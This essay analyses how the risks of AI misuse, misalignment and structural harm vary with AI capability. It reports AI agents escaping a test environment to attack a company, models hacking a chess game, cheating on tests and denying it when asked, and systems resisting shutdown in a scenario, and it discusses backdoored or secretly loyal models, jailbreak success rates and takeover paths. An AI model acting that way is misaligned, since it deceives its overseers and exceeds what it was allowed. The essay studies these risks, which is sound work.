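1 − (1 − s × d)ⁿ

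If 200 people try to cause a catastrophe over a decade, each has a 1 in 5,000 chance of succeeding if not stopped, and defences stop half the attacks, the chance of a catastrophe is about 2%. It rises to 2.8% if AI makes each person 1.4 times as likely to succeed, and to 18% if AI makes them ten times as likely. AI might also increase the number of people who try, since some who would never have attempted something very difficult might attempt it once it is easier.

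The best public evidence on how much AI helps comes from a randomised trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. A randomly chosen 77 could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Neither group received written protocols or human guidance.

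Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of AI users also completed 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and AI users succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

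AI can help with most steps of a project and still make little difference to the final result if one step remains hard. In the trial, the models gave participants usable instructions for growing cells, but often gave them the wrong sequences and materials for assembling pieces of DNA. Suppose a project has five independent steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is about 3%. If AI raises every step to 90%, the chance of finishing is about 59%. But if one step instead has a 10% chance and AI doesn't help with it, the chance of finishing can't exceed 10%, even if AI makes the other four certain. Misuse risk might therefore stay low for years while AI gets better at most of the relevant skills, then rise steeply once AI can help with the last hard step.

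Tests done entirely on computers produced more alarming results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. But laboratory work also takes practical skills that are hard to learn from text, and both groups in Hong and colleagues' trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A forecaster relying on benchmarks alone would therefore probably have overestimated how much the models of 2025 helped with laboratory work.

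But those models are now old. If progress has continued at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, the best models of December 2026 are further ahead of those in the trial than GPT-5 was of GPT-4.5. Developers' assessments have also changed. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026) treats that model as having reached the company's threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, Anthropic judged that a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in capability.

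A developer that thinks its model has crossed a threshold can add safeguards, which Hong and colleagues deliberately left out. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, reports that a single attempt to get help with biological weapons breaks the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 2.9% of the time and those of Google's Gemini 4 Neon 6.2% of the time. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 24 of them would have about an even chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards at least once.

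Attempts to break safeguards are probably far from independent, because some people are much better at it than others. In one set of results that Gray Swan reports from public contests in breaking various kinds of safeguards, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. Some of the rest may have given up early. Even so, good safeguards seem to do more to reduce the number of people who can misuse a model than to reduce the danger from the most skilled. They are also of little use on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

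AI can carry out cyberattacks without human help, and real attacks have already happened. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had asked them to, so this was a case of misalignment. But a criminal could use the same skill, and the defence of uniform estimates relies on abilities like this one, which serve both misaligned systems and malicious users.

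Ruth's dictator may already have scientists and hackers, but he lacks enough people willing to carry out orders that most soldiers and officials would refuse. AI helps him once it can replace those soldiers and officials. That requires reliable work across many jobs, so this form of misuse probably depends more on general ability than a biological attack does. Few people are also in a position to try it, and the defences are mostly courts, elections and rival centres of power, which better AI does not automatically strengthen.

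### Why better AI also helps defenders

AI improves defenders' tools as well as attackers', so software can become safer even as attackers' tools get much better. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws, and its owner uses an AI tool to find and fix 60 of them. An attacker with a slightly better tool finds the same 60 and ten more, so he has ten flaws to use. A few years later, the owner's tool finds 95 flaws and the attacker's finds the same 95 and two more, so he has only two to use.

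The result depends on the gap between attacker and owner, and on whether the owner looks for flaws. If a hospital never updates its software, the attacker can use 70 flaws at first and 97 later. Misuse risk in hacking could therefore fall for well-run organisations while rising for neglected ones. It could also rise overall for a few years, while attackers adopt new tools faster than owners repair old systems, and then fall.

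AI helps defenders less in biology than in computer security. It may speed up vaccine design and outbreak detection, but factories still have to make the vaccines and people still have to take them. A software company can fix a flaw on millions of computers overnight, but there is no equivalent for the human immune system. A forecaster who expects highly capable AI therefore has a better argument that the risk from hacking will start to fall than that the risk from engineered pandemics will.

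Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb and recover from harm, rather than on keeping AI out of the wrong hands. The case for this is strongest for attacks that do limited damage and that defenders can learn from, and much weaker for an attack that could kill millions the first time it worked.

### Misalignment as ability, opportunity and propensity

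A misaligned system causes a catastrophe only if it is able to do enough damage, has the opportunity, and tends to act against its developers' intentions. As a rough approximation, the risk is the product of the three:

misalignment risk = ability × opportunity × propensity

Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* argues that all three grow with capability. Redwood Research studies how to use AI systems safely even if they might be working against their developers.

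The simplest way that risk depends on capability is that a system must be able to cause the harm. Escaping human control is hard, and taking over the world afterwards is much harder, because an escaped system would have to outcompete everyone else. A weak system could not take over even if its developer were completely reckless.

More capable AI systems have more opportunity to cause harm because people give them more to do. At the time of the essay, people mostly checked AI systems' work and seldom let them act alone when the stakes were high. Redwood Research expects developers to run stronger systems with wide permissions and little supervision because this will be so productive. Heavier use can increase the total amount of misbehaviour even if the rate falls. For example, a model that misbehaves in 0.8% of a million runs does so 8,000 times, which is more than the 6,280 times for a model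 that misbehaves in 62.8% of ten thousand runs.

The argument about propensity is less direct. Redwood Research worries about systems that strategically deceive their developers, and thinks these become more likely as systems get better at opaque reasoning, meaning reasoning that doesn't appear in text people can read. It also expects more of AI's future abilities to come from reinforcement learning on long tasks, which rewards a system for its results. Redwood Research thinks this kind of training makes misalignment more likely. On this account, the methods that produce capability also tend to produce bad aims or make them harder to notice. Capability itself isn't the source, so a developer who found other methods might get capability without bad aims.

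Redwood Research has guessed how large the risk would be if a company made no special effort against hidden misalignment, expressed as an equivalent chance of AI takeover. The guesses are about 0.25% for AI that makes AI research and development three times as fast, 5% for AI that makes it ten times as fast, and 25% for AI just capable enough to automate it fully. Redwood Research stresses that these figures are very uncertain. If they are roughly right, most of the risk appears within a fairly narrow range of capability, around the point where AI can replace much of human intellectual work.

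### Whether more capable systems misbehave more

Of the three factors, propensity is the easiest to test on existing models and the one with the weakest case for a steady rise. Most of the evidence concerns reward hacking, which means getting credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in how someone checks it. Gray Swan puts AI agents through 25 scenarios and counts the share of runs in which they cheat. These are some of the results from December 2026, as Gray Swan and Faisal give them:

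| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The strongest models are among those that cheated least, the opposite of what we would expect if capability made models cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 also cheated less than the earlier Claude Opus 5. The figures are imprecise, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but this uncertainty is small compared with the gap between rates of 0.8% and 62.8%.

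The table shows that a model can be highly capable without cheating often. It doesn't show that capability reduces cheating, because the companies with the best models may also put the most work into preventing it. It also doesn't rank the models on overall safety. Faisal notes that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

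Other comparisons go the opposite way. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, told models to win at chess against a program they could not beat. In the final figures, given in Ward's *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (2026), OpenAI's o1-preview tried to win by hacking in 36% of its runs, and the later and stronger o3 hacked the game in 88%. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites a finding from the testing organisation METR that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode.

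Training seems to explain more of this than capability does. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on office and programming tasks that offered shortcuts, such as skipping a required check. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, were built from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, which learned mostly from examples of good answers, cheated 0.6% of the time, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned by reinforcement, cheated 13.9% of the time. Their later training also differed in other ways, so Thaman can't attribute the whole difference to reinforcement learning, but the result fits Redwood Research's worry about where new abilities come from.

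Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cheated in Thaman's main tests. But each model attempted 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks, so a model that cheats in 4% of runs would have about a one-in-twenty chance of showing no cheating. Models with cheating rates close to zero also cheated more on harder versions of the tasks. Thaman attributes this to training that suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution.

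If so, cheating depends on how hard a task is compared with what the model can do. A more capable model can solve more tasks honestly, so it should cheat less on any fixed set of them. But people give more capable models harder tasks. Palisade Research's game was impossible to win fairly, which may be why o3 cheated so often there. To predict how often future systems will cheat, a forecaster has to consider how capable they will be and also guess how far the tasks people give them will exceed their ability.

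The setting also affects how often AI agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. When agents learned that work would count if it passed the visible tests, 33% cheated before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. One way people use capable AI more heavily is to run many agents together. Greater opportunity can therefore raise propensity, in which case multiplying the three factors as if they were independent would understate the risk.

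Instructions also have a large effect. When Kouremetis told models not to cheat and warned them of the consequences, the average cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more. Thaman cut cheating by 88% just by closing off the shortcuts. Developers can therefore lower propensity in several ways without making their systems less capable.

Cheating on a programming task may be weak evidence of takeover risk, because most cheating looks like an attempt to finish the job, and a system could do a lot of it without any lasting aim. However, Faisal reports Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave more seriously. A low rate of cheating is also reassuring only if the tests catch most of the cheating. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute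 tested five leading models on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked. Someone who thinks that capable systems will be better at concealing misbehaviour should give low measured rates less weight as capability grows.

Even a real fall in propensity might not reduce the overall risk. If ability and opportunity each triple, propensity has to fall to less than a ninth of its old level for the risk to go down. The drop in propensity from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Neon is a little less than eightfold, which would not be enough in that case.

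### Steady rises, thresholds and turning points

The premise that risk rises with capability is most secure at low levels of capability. A system that can't help with the hard part of an attack adds little to misuse risk, and a system that can't outmanoeuvre people can't take over, whatever its propensity to try. At higher levels, misuse risk rises in steps as AI overcomes particular obstacles, and it may fall where defenders can quickly use the same tools. Misalignment risk probably rises steeply as AI gets close to automating intellectual work, unless developers reduce propensity faster than they increase what their systems can do and are allowed to do. Tests of current models make such a fast reduction conceivable, but they do not show that it will happen.

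Because risk rises steeply with capability, a risk estimate depends heavily on exactly how capable AI is expected to become. Suppose Ruth and Owen both accept Redwood Research's three guesses. Ruth gives an 80% chance to AI that fully automates AI research, 15% to AI that makes it ten times as fast, and 5% to AI that makes it three times as fast. Her risk estimate comes to about 21%. Owen gives the same outcomes 1%, 9% and 90%, and his estimate comes to about 0.9%. These results are close to their original estimates of 20% and 1%. Owen's is low even though he expects AI to at least triple the speed of AI research.

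Misuse and misalignment risk need not rise at the same level of AI capability. An AI system that gives excellent advice but can't run a project by itself might be very useful to a terrorist and nearly incapable of taking over. Suppose that with weak AI the chance of a misuse catastrophe is 1% and the chance of a misalignment catastrophe is 0.2%. With AI that is an excellent adviser the chances are 10% and 1%, and with AI that can do everything they are 12% and 25%. If three people accept these numbers but are each sure of a different level of capability, the one who expects weak AI and the one who expects an adviser will disagree mainly about misuse. The one who expects an adviser and the one who expects AI that can do everything will disagree mainly about misalignment. In both cases, the person who expects more capable AI will have the higher estimate for both risks, because both rise with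 capability.

That pattern would break if one of the risks started to fall as AI became more capable. If defences improved so much that the chance of catastrophic misuse was only 6% with the most capable AI, the person who expects AI that can do everything would put misuse at 6% and misalignment at 25%. The person who expects an excellent adviser would put them at 10% and 1%. The first would be more worried about misalignment and the second about misuse, even though they disagreed only about capability.

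## Structural harms, and harms that shrink as AI improves

A company can replace half its staff with AI that works as intended and that nobody has misused. Structural harms like this depend on how people use AI and on the rules they live under, so it is less clear that such harms rise with capability. Some other harms, such as accidents caused by unreliable software, should become less likely as AI improves.

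### Equal capability, unequal disruption

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five possible futures against which officials can test their policies. Each future has a score from 1 to 5 on six scales, including these five:

| Future | Capability | Adoption | Security | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
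| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |

Even a capability score of 1 means AI much better than the systems of mid-2026. A 3 means AI that matches an average person at most intellectual tasks, and a 5 means AI that beats experts at virtually all of them. High scores are good for security and cooperation but bad for job displacement, which measures how much AI replaces workers rather than assisting them.

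Slow Burn and Open Frontier have equally capable AI, but displacement is two points higher in Open Frontier. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also differ by two points. Average displacement is only one point higher in the futures with a capability of 3 than in those with a capability of 1. Open Frontier also has more displacement than Augmented Growth, even though AI is much more capable in Augmented Growth.

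These scores are assumptions. The team deliberately chose contrasting futures, left out any new UK government policy, and did not assign probabilities. The scores show only that the team and the experts it consulted found these combinations plausible.

### Job loss and inequality

AI's capability limits which jobs it could affect. The Government Office for Science cites an estimate that around 60% of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, but this includes both jobs where AI would help the worker and jobs where it would replace them.

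The AI systems in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy are almost identical. In Augmented Growth, laws, social expectations and a shortage of computing power keep people involved in most tasks. Most firms use AI to produce more instead of employing far fewer people, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, AI costs much less than a human worker, most firms automate many jobs that people can do remotely, and only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Capability therefore determines how many jobs are at risk, but firms and governments strongly influence how many disappear.

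Even so, the barriers that protect jobs may weaken as AI improves. The Government Office for Science assumes that in the futures with the most displacement, firms that adopt AI quickly will outcompete slower ones, and some will accept legal risks to keep up that pace. It also warns that the protections in Augmented Growth may not last through the 2030s. Someone who expects very capable AI has some reason to expect more job loss, especially over several decades.

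Inequality depends heavily on who owns the AI and how governments tax and spend. In Take-Off, unemployment is very high but the economy grows fast, because the owners of AI and other assets spend and invest so much. In Transformation Economy, much of the profit goes to two American companies, and falling wages in Britain reduce what people there can buy.

AI could also slow the rate at which poorer countries catch up with richer ones. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, up from about 2% recently, and developing economies to grow by close to 6%, up from 4.4% in 2025. Developing economies would still grow faster, but their lead would shrink from about 2.4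 percentage points to about one.

### Racing and democratic control

More powerful AI gives companies and states more to gain from being first, but it also makes a careless mistake more harmful. Suppose a government is deciding whether to skip safety tests to keep up with a rival. Falling behind would do it 10 units of harm, and skipping the tests would add a 5% chance of an accident that does 100 units, which is an expected harm of 5, so it skips them. If AI becomes more powerful and both harms triple, falling behind does 30 units of harm against an expected 15 from skipping the tests, and the government still skips them. But if the harm from falling behind triples and the harm from an accident grows tenfold, the expected harm from skipping the tests rises to 50, which is more than 30, and the government runs them.

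This may be why the two futures with a capability of 3 have cooperation scores at opposite ends of the scale. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents push allied countries to agree on safety standards. In Take-Off, where AI is even more capable, the United States and China are in an arms race and neglect safety. An agreement that each side could verify would greatly reduce the fear of falling behind, however capable AI is, so institutions probably matter more here than capability.

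However, uniform estimates can be defended even if capability doesn't cause racing. A forecaster's estimates depend on how often she thinks the two occur together, and racing could also produce capable AI. Rivals spend more and move faster, so futures with very capable AI may tend to be ones in which somebody raced. The correlation could also be negative. In Open Frontier, international conflict disrupts the supply of computer chips and slows AI progress.

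The UK scenarios have no scale for democratic control, but they describe several ways people could lose it. Of these, propaganda requires the least capable AI. Even in Slow Burn, hostile states use large numbers of AI agents to hold persuasive conversations with voters. Handing decisions to AI is a bigger danger when AI is more capable, because people have more reason to trust it. In Transformation Economy, people keep the final say over important decisions but overrule AI less and less. In Take-Off, they mostly approve recommendations they struggle to understand.

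At any given time, most democracies have access to similar AI models. If citizens lose control of their governments in some democracies but not others, differences in courts, elections and the press are a more likely explanation than differences in AI capability. Capability could still explain why the danger grows in all of them over time, which matters to Ruth and Owen's disagreement because they are forecasting for the whole world.

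Capability may therefore raise the risk of structural harms without being the main influence on it. Suppose the chance of a severe unemployment crisis is 40% if AI becomes highly capable and 20% if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives high capability a 60% chance would put the risk at 32%, and one who gives it a 10% chance would put it at 22%. The first estimate is only about one and a half times the second. If the first forecaster also expected governments to halve the risk in both futures, her estimate would fall to 16%, below the second forecaster's. We should therefore expect estimates of structural harms to correlate only weakly with estimates of misuse and misalignment.

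### Accidents from unreliable systems

AI can also do harm by failing at its task. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that the AI systems people rely on often don't work, and that debates about AI ethics tend to overlook this. They used case studies to sort the failures into types. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduced their list of failure types and warned that people may rely too much on a system because they misunderstand what it can do. Some failures appear only in real use, after a system has passed its tests.

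Since then, AI has become much more reliable on tasks of any given length. The Government Office for Science cites METR's measurements of the software tasks that leading models complete about half the time. The time a person needs for these tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. If we assume that in each minute's worth of work a model is equally likely to make a mistake that ruins the task, the 2024 model would almost always fail a one-hour task, while the 2026 model would fail about 6% of the time.

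But the tendency to give better models harder tasks matters for accidents as well as cheating. Someone who gives the 2026 model a 12-hour job faces the same 50% chance of failure as someone who gave the 2024 model a four-minute job, with much more at stake. METR's figures also come mostly from software, where work is easy to check, so they may not apply to medicine or management.

People may also stop checking a system once it seems reliable. If an AI system makes a serious mistake in 10% of cases and its users catch 95% of the mistakes, 0.5% of cases go wrong. If a better system makes a serious mistake in 2% of cases but its users catch only half of them, 1% go wrong. Accidents could therefore become more common if people start to trust AI before it is reliable enough to go unchecked, then become rarer as it improves further. In Take-Off, errors are exceptionally rare, and the main danger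 comes from very competent systems pursuing the wrong aims.

Weak AI is not especially dangerous if people recognise its weakness. In Slow Burn, people give AI little freedom to act, and its mistakes are mostly minor, such as deleting emails. A forecaster who worries about unreliable AI must therefore expect both that AI will remain unreliable and that people will trust it more than it deserves.

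### A crash if AI disappoints

Investors have bet heavily on AI becoming capable and profitable. According to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026), the Bank of England estimates that the largest cloud computing companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, and that their debts and other financial commitments exceed $4 trillion. The Bank warned that this financing could come under strain if expected AI revenue fell.

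The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing of AI "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", which makes trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chipmaker invests in a company that then buys its chips. Croucher's *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia has invested in its own customers and backed loans for their data centres. The European Central Bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) notes that current share prices depend on very ambitious earnings expectations and that circular financing makes real demand hard to measure.

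If AI disappointed investors, share prices would fall and some borrowers would be unable to repay their debts. Lenders might then cut credit to unrelated businesses, and investors who had borrowed money might have to sell other assets, such as government bonds. In the UK scenarios, the market crashes in 2028 in both futures with a capability of 1, but in none of those with more capable AI. In Slow Burn, many start-ups collapse and British firms invest less, but Britain avoids a recession.

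### Deaths that better AI might prevent

Tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how many people these diseases would kill in 2050, depending on how fast AI progresses by 2030. The median expert forecast was 1.65 million deaths after slow progress and 500,000 after rapid progress. Superforecasters and members of the public also expected fewer deaths after rapid progress, but by a smaller margin.

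Many forecasters doubted that treatments discovered by AI would make much difference in the near term, because deaths from these diseases are largely due to poverty and poor health systems. Others thought AI might reduce poverty itself. The effect of AI capability could also be larger than the forecasts suggest if progress is slow until 2030 and then speeds up, since that would leave well over a decade for better AI to reduce deaths by 2050.

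These forecasts provide a useful test, though few people would list malaria among the risks of AI. Suppose two people accept both medians as their own conditional estimates and consider only these two futures. The one who gives rapid progress a 60% chance should expect 960,000 deaths a year, and the one who gives it a 10% chance about 1.5 million. If beliefs about capability explain why Ruth is so worried about AI takeover, she should be more hopeful than Owen about tuberculosis. If she simply tends to worry, she should be more pessimistic than he is about both takeover and tuberculosis.

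### Fearing both failure and success

People who expect very capable AI should give lower estimates than others do for the risk of a crash caused by disappointing AI, just as they should for the risk of blunders in the two-future model. Expecting AI to be more capable than others do therefore can't by itself justify unusually high estimates for both this kind of crash and a catastrophe caused by AI becoming too powerful.

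One possible explanation is that they are less certain than other people about how capable AI will become. Suppose the chance of a crash is 40% if AI turns out weak and 5% if it turns out moderately or highly capable. Suppose the chance of takeover is zero with weak AI, 1% with moderately capable AI and 25% with highly capable AI. Someone who is sure that AI will be moderately capable would put the crash at 5% and takeover at 1%. Someone who thinks AI is equally likely to be weak or highly capable would put them at 22.5% and 12.5%. Both of the second person's estimates are much higher, although the two people agree on the risks at each level of capability.

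This explanation has a limit. Suppose a third forecaster, Nina, gives a 60% chance to a crash caused by AI failing and a 20% chance to an AI takeover, and thinks these can't both happen. AI then succeeds in at most 40% of the futures she considers, so takeover must have at least a 50% chance in those futures to have a 20% chance overall. Ruth could reach the same 20% by giving highly capable AI an 80% chance and takeover a 25% chance if that happens. Nina would then think successful AI is at least twice as dangerous as Ruth does, and their beliefs about capability can't explain that difference.

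Nina might reply that her two fears could come true at different times. Telecommunications companies invested far too much in the late 1990s and many went bankrupt, but as Croucher notes, demand eventually caught up with the networks they had built. AI could likewise disappoint investors in 2028 and become very powerful by 2045. A crash might also make a later catastrophe more likely, since companies cut their investment in safety research in both of the UK scenarios with a crash. This reply doesn't work if Nina thinks AI has reached a permanent limit.

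Companies might also deploy weak systems widely before strong ones arrive. In Open Frontier, AI has a capability score of only 1, but businesses often give it a lot of freedom, and operators occasionally lose control of systems that then avoid being shut down. If Nina thinks companies are generally careless, she has reason to expect more accidents from unreliable systems now and more danger from powerful ones later. Her belief that companies are careless would then be a common cause of both fears, separate from capability.

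Finally, AI shares could crash even if AI succeeds. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 share index fell 4.4% in early November 2026 after American voters backed limits on data centres. Later that month, the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 10% in a week. *Has AI's honeymoon ended on Wall Street?* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that it lost 5.28% on one day of that week. Croucher mentions high interest rates, the stock market debut of Anthropic and a scandal at Nvidia, whose quarterly revenue had more than doubled in a year. None of these is a sign that AI had become less promising, and share prices had partly recovered within days.

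Better AI can cause share prices to fall. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* (2025) reports that shares in many AI suppliers fell in January 2025 after China's DeepSeek released a new reasoning model. DeepSeek had trained it for a fraction of what Western competitors spent, which suggested that powerful AI might need fewer expensive chips than investors had assumed. The Brussels Times' *Eurozone faces dual threat of sovereign debt shifts and AI market turmoil* (2026) reports that the ECB still sees competition from cheaper models as a threat to AI companies' expected earnings. If Nina's 60% is for any kind of crash, some of it may come from futures in which AI is cheap, widespread and very capable, and in which she could also reasonably fear a takeover.

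## Risks that stay opposed when capability is held fixed

Two people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree about whether anyone will control it, who will be able to use it, and which disaster would come first. Any of these disagreements can make one more worried about dictators and the other more worried about runaway AI. The defence's fourth premise is that such effects are too weak to cancel the effect of capability.

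### Control

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean AI that does every kind of intellectual work much better than people. Roughly, an AI system is aligned if it tries to do what its designers or users want.

1. AGI would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. Power helps with almost any aim, so an AGI with aims of its own would have a reason to take power from people.
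3. An AGI aligned with its operators would do what they want, so they could use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Nobody can carry out a long plan with an AGI that keeps pursuing different aims.

All else being equal, better alignment therefore lowers the risk of takeover and raises the risk of catastrophic misuse.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung credit Simon Friederich with much of the argument about misuse. He argued in 2023 that people with a near-monopoly on aligned AGI might have far more power than any existing technology provides. This danger would last as long as aligned AGI existed. Even if the first operators were kind, they could change their minds or lose their jobs to someone worse.

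The second step is open to doubt. Taking over the world is risky, and an AI system might do better by pursuing its aim directly. The reply is that a system far more able than people might be able to take power with little effort or risk, and could keep pursuing its aim directly at the same time. Much depends on whether the aim is open-ended. More power is always useful to a system trying to make as much money as possible, but not to one trying to book a flight by Tuesday. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that a misaligned system with limited aims, or one that acts on habits instead of long-term plans, might pose a much smaller risk of takeover. Someone who expects AI like that can think takeover is unlikely without thinking that people will be good at alignment.

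The fourth step matters most for coups, in which AI would replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to help. A head of state could order that military AI systems obey only him. An insider at an AI company could train a model to be secretly loyal to him, then wait for the army and the civil service to adopt it. A small group could keep the best AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and persuade better than its opponents. All these plans fail if the AI pursues its own goals instead of the plotters'.

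However, a coup attempt can raise the risk of an AI takeover. The plotter has to give AI systems weapons and authority, and he can't have many people check what they do, because he turned to AI to avoid depending on people. If the systems are only pretending to be loyal, they may keep the power they seize. Plotters decide whether to attempt a coup based on whether they believe their AI is loyal, but the result depends on whether it is, so overconfidence would make both a coup and a takeover more likely. A dictator who succeeded might also hand more and more decisions to AI to stay ahead of his rivals, and eventually be unable to take them back.

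Alignment also comes in degrees. An AI system might be too unreliable to run a dictatorship for decades but obedient enough to carry out one devastating attack. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that some forms of alignment could make catastrophic misuse much easier while doing little to prevent takeover.

The two-future model excluded this possibility because in it people either control highly capable AI or don't. A forecaster might instead think such AI has a 20% chance of being out of control, a 40% chance of being reliably obedient and a 40% chance of falling somewhere in between. If AI in the middle group makes both harms possible, misuse is possible in 80% of these futures and takeover in 60%. With a 60% chance of high capability, and a 20% chance of each harm where it is possible, she would put misuse at 9.6% and takeover at 7.2%. If researchers then made the in-between systems reliably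 obedient, her takeover estimate would fall to 2.4% and her misuse estimate would stay the same. Better alignment increases misuse risk only if it makes AI useful to people who couldn't have misused it before.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that the tradeoff doesn't follow from the meaning of alignment. An AI system aligned with the interests of everyone who matters morally would ignore nobody's interests. The tradeoff arises in practice because methods for aligning AI with everyone also work for aligning it with a few people. A company could train a model to serve all of humanity, and a government could then seize the company and use the same methods to retrain the model to serve only a few people.

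An AI system can share the aims people have at one time, or it can update its aims as theirs change. Suppose a company trains a system in 2030 to share its directors' aims, and by 2035 the directors want to take over the country. A system that still has the 2030 aims won't help them. But it may also become misaligned if the directors change their minds for good reasons, because it will keep pursuing the old aims. A system that adopts the directors' new aims avoids that problem, but it would be much more useful to them in a coup.

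### Training AI to refuse harmful orders

An AI system that followed ordinary instructions but refused to help with attacks or coups would lower both risks. Developers already train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and being harmless means refusing some requests. But to prevent a catastrophe, these refusals have to hold up under several kinds of pressure.

Safeguards have to hold up against users who look for ways around them. In 2025, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung saw no solution in sight to this problem for language models, partly because a user can word a request in so many ways.

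Refusals also have to hold up against people who can change the model. A small amount of further training can undo them, and anyone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can do that training. This includes the developer and anyone who steals the weights. A developer could also plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model stop refusing one person's requests.

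The developer first has to want the model to refuse the developer's own orders. Most customers prefer an assistant that does what they ask, and a government buying AI for its army will probably insist on one.

Safety researchers often want AI to be corrigible, meaning that people can change its aims if they turn out to be wrong. But if an AI system accepts corrections from its developer, whoever controls the developer can retrain it to help with a coup. If it resists all changes, people can't fix any bad aims that it acquired by accident. The tradeoff between takeover and misuse therefore depends partly on who can change the AI. Requiring several independent institutions to approve every change might reduce both risks, since one plotter could not retrain the system alone but people could still fix its aims.

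Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suspect a separate tradeoff, in which making AGI less of an agent lowers the risk of takeover but raises the risk of misuse. A highly capable agent with a firm aim of resisting misuse could watch for tricks and defend itself, whereas a system that only answers questions can't deliberately resist anything. They think that making today's systems less agentic may instead lower the risk of misuse, because agents give attackers more ways in and can do more damage.

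They consider research on robustness promising because it aims to keep a system's behaviour stable under attack without giving anyone finer control over it. They also recommend AI control, which means limiting what AI systems can do and monitoring them in case they are misaligned. The same monitoring could help catch people who misuse the systems.

If refusals can work, people who agree about capability can still disagree about how likely AI is to stay under control and refuse misuse, which moves their estimates of takeover and misuse in the same direction. Suppose two people both give highly capable AI a 60% chance. Both also think that takeover has a 20% chance if such AI escapes control, and that misuse has a 20% chance if it obeys any order. One of them thinks that such AI has a 45% chance of escaping control, a 45% chance of obeying any order and a 10% chance of obeying only within limits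 that nobody can remove, so she puts takeover and misuse at 5.4% each. The other gives these outcomes chances of 10%, 10% and 80%, so he puts each harm at 1.2%, and her estimates are four and a half times his.

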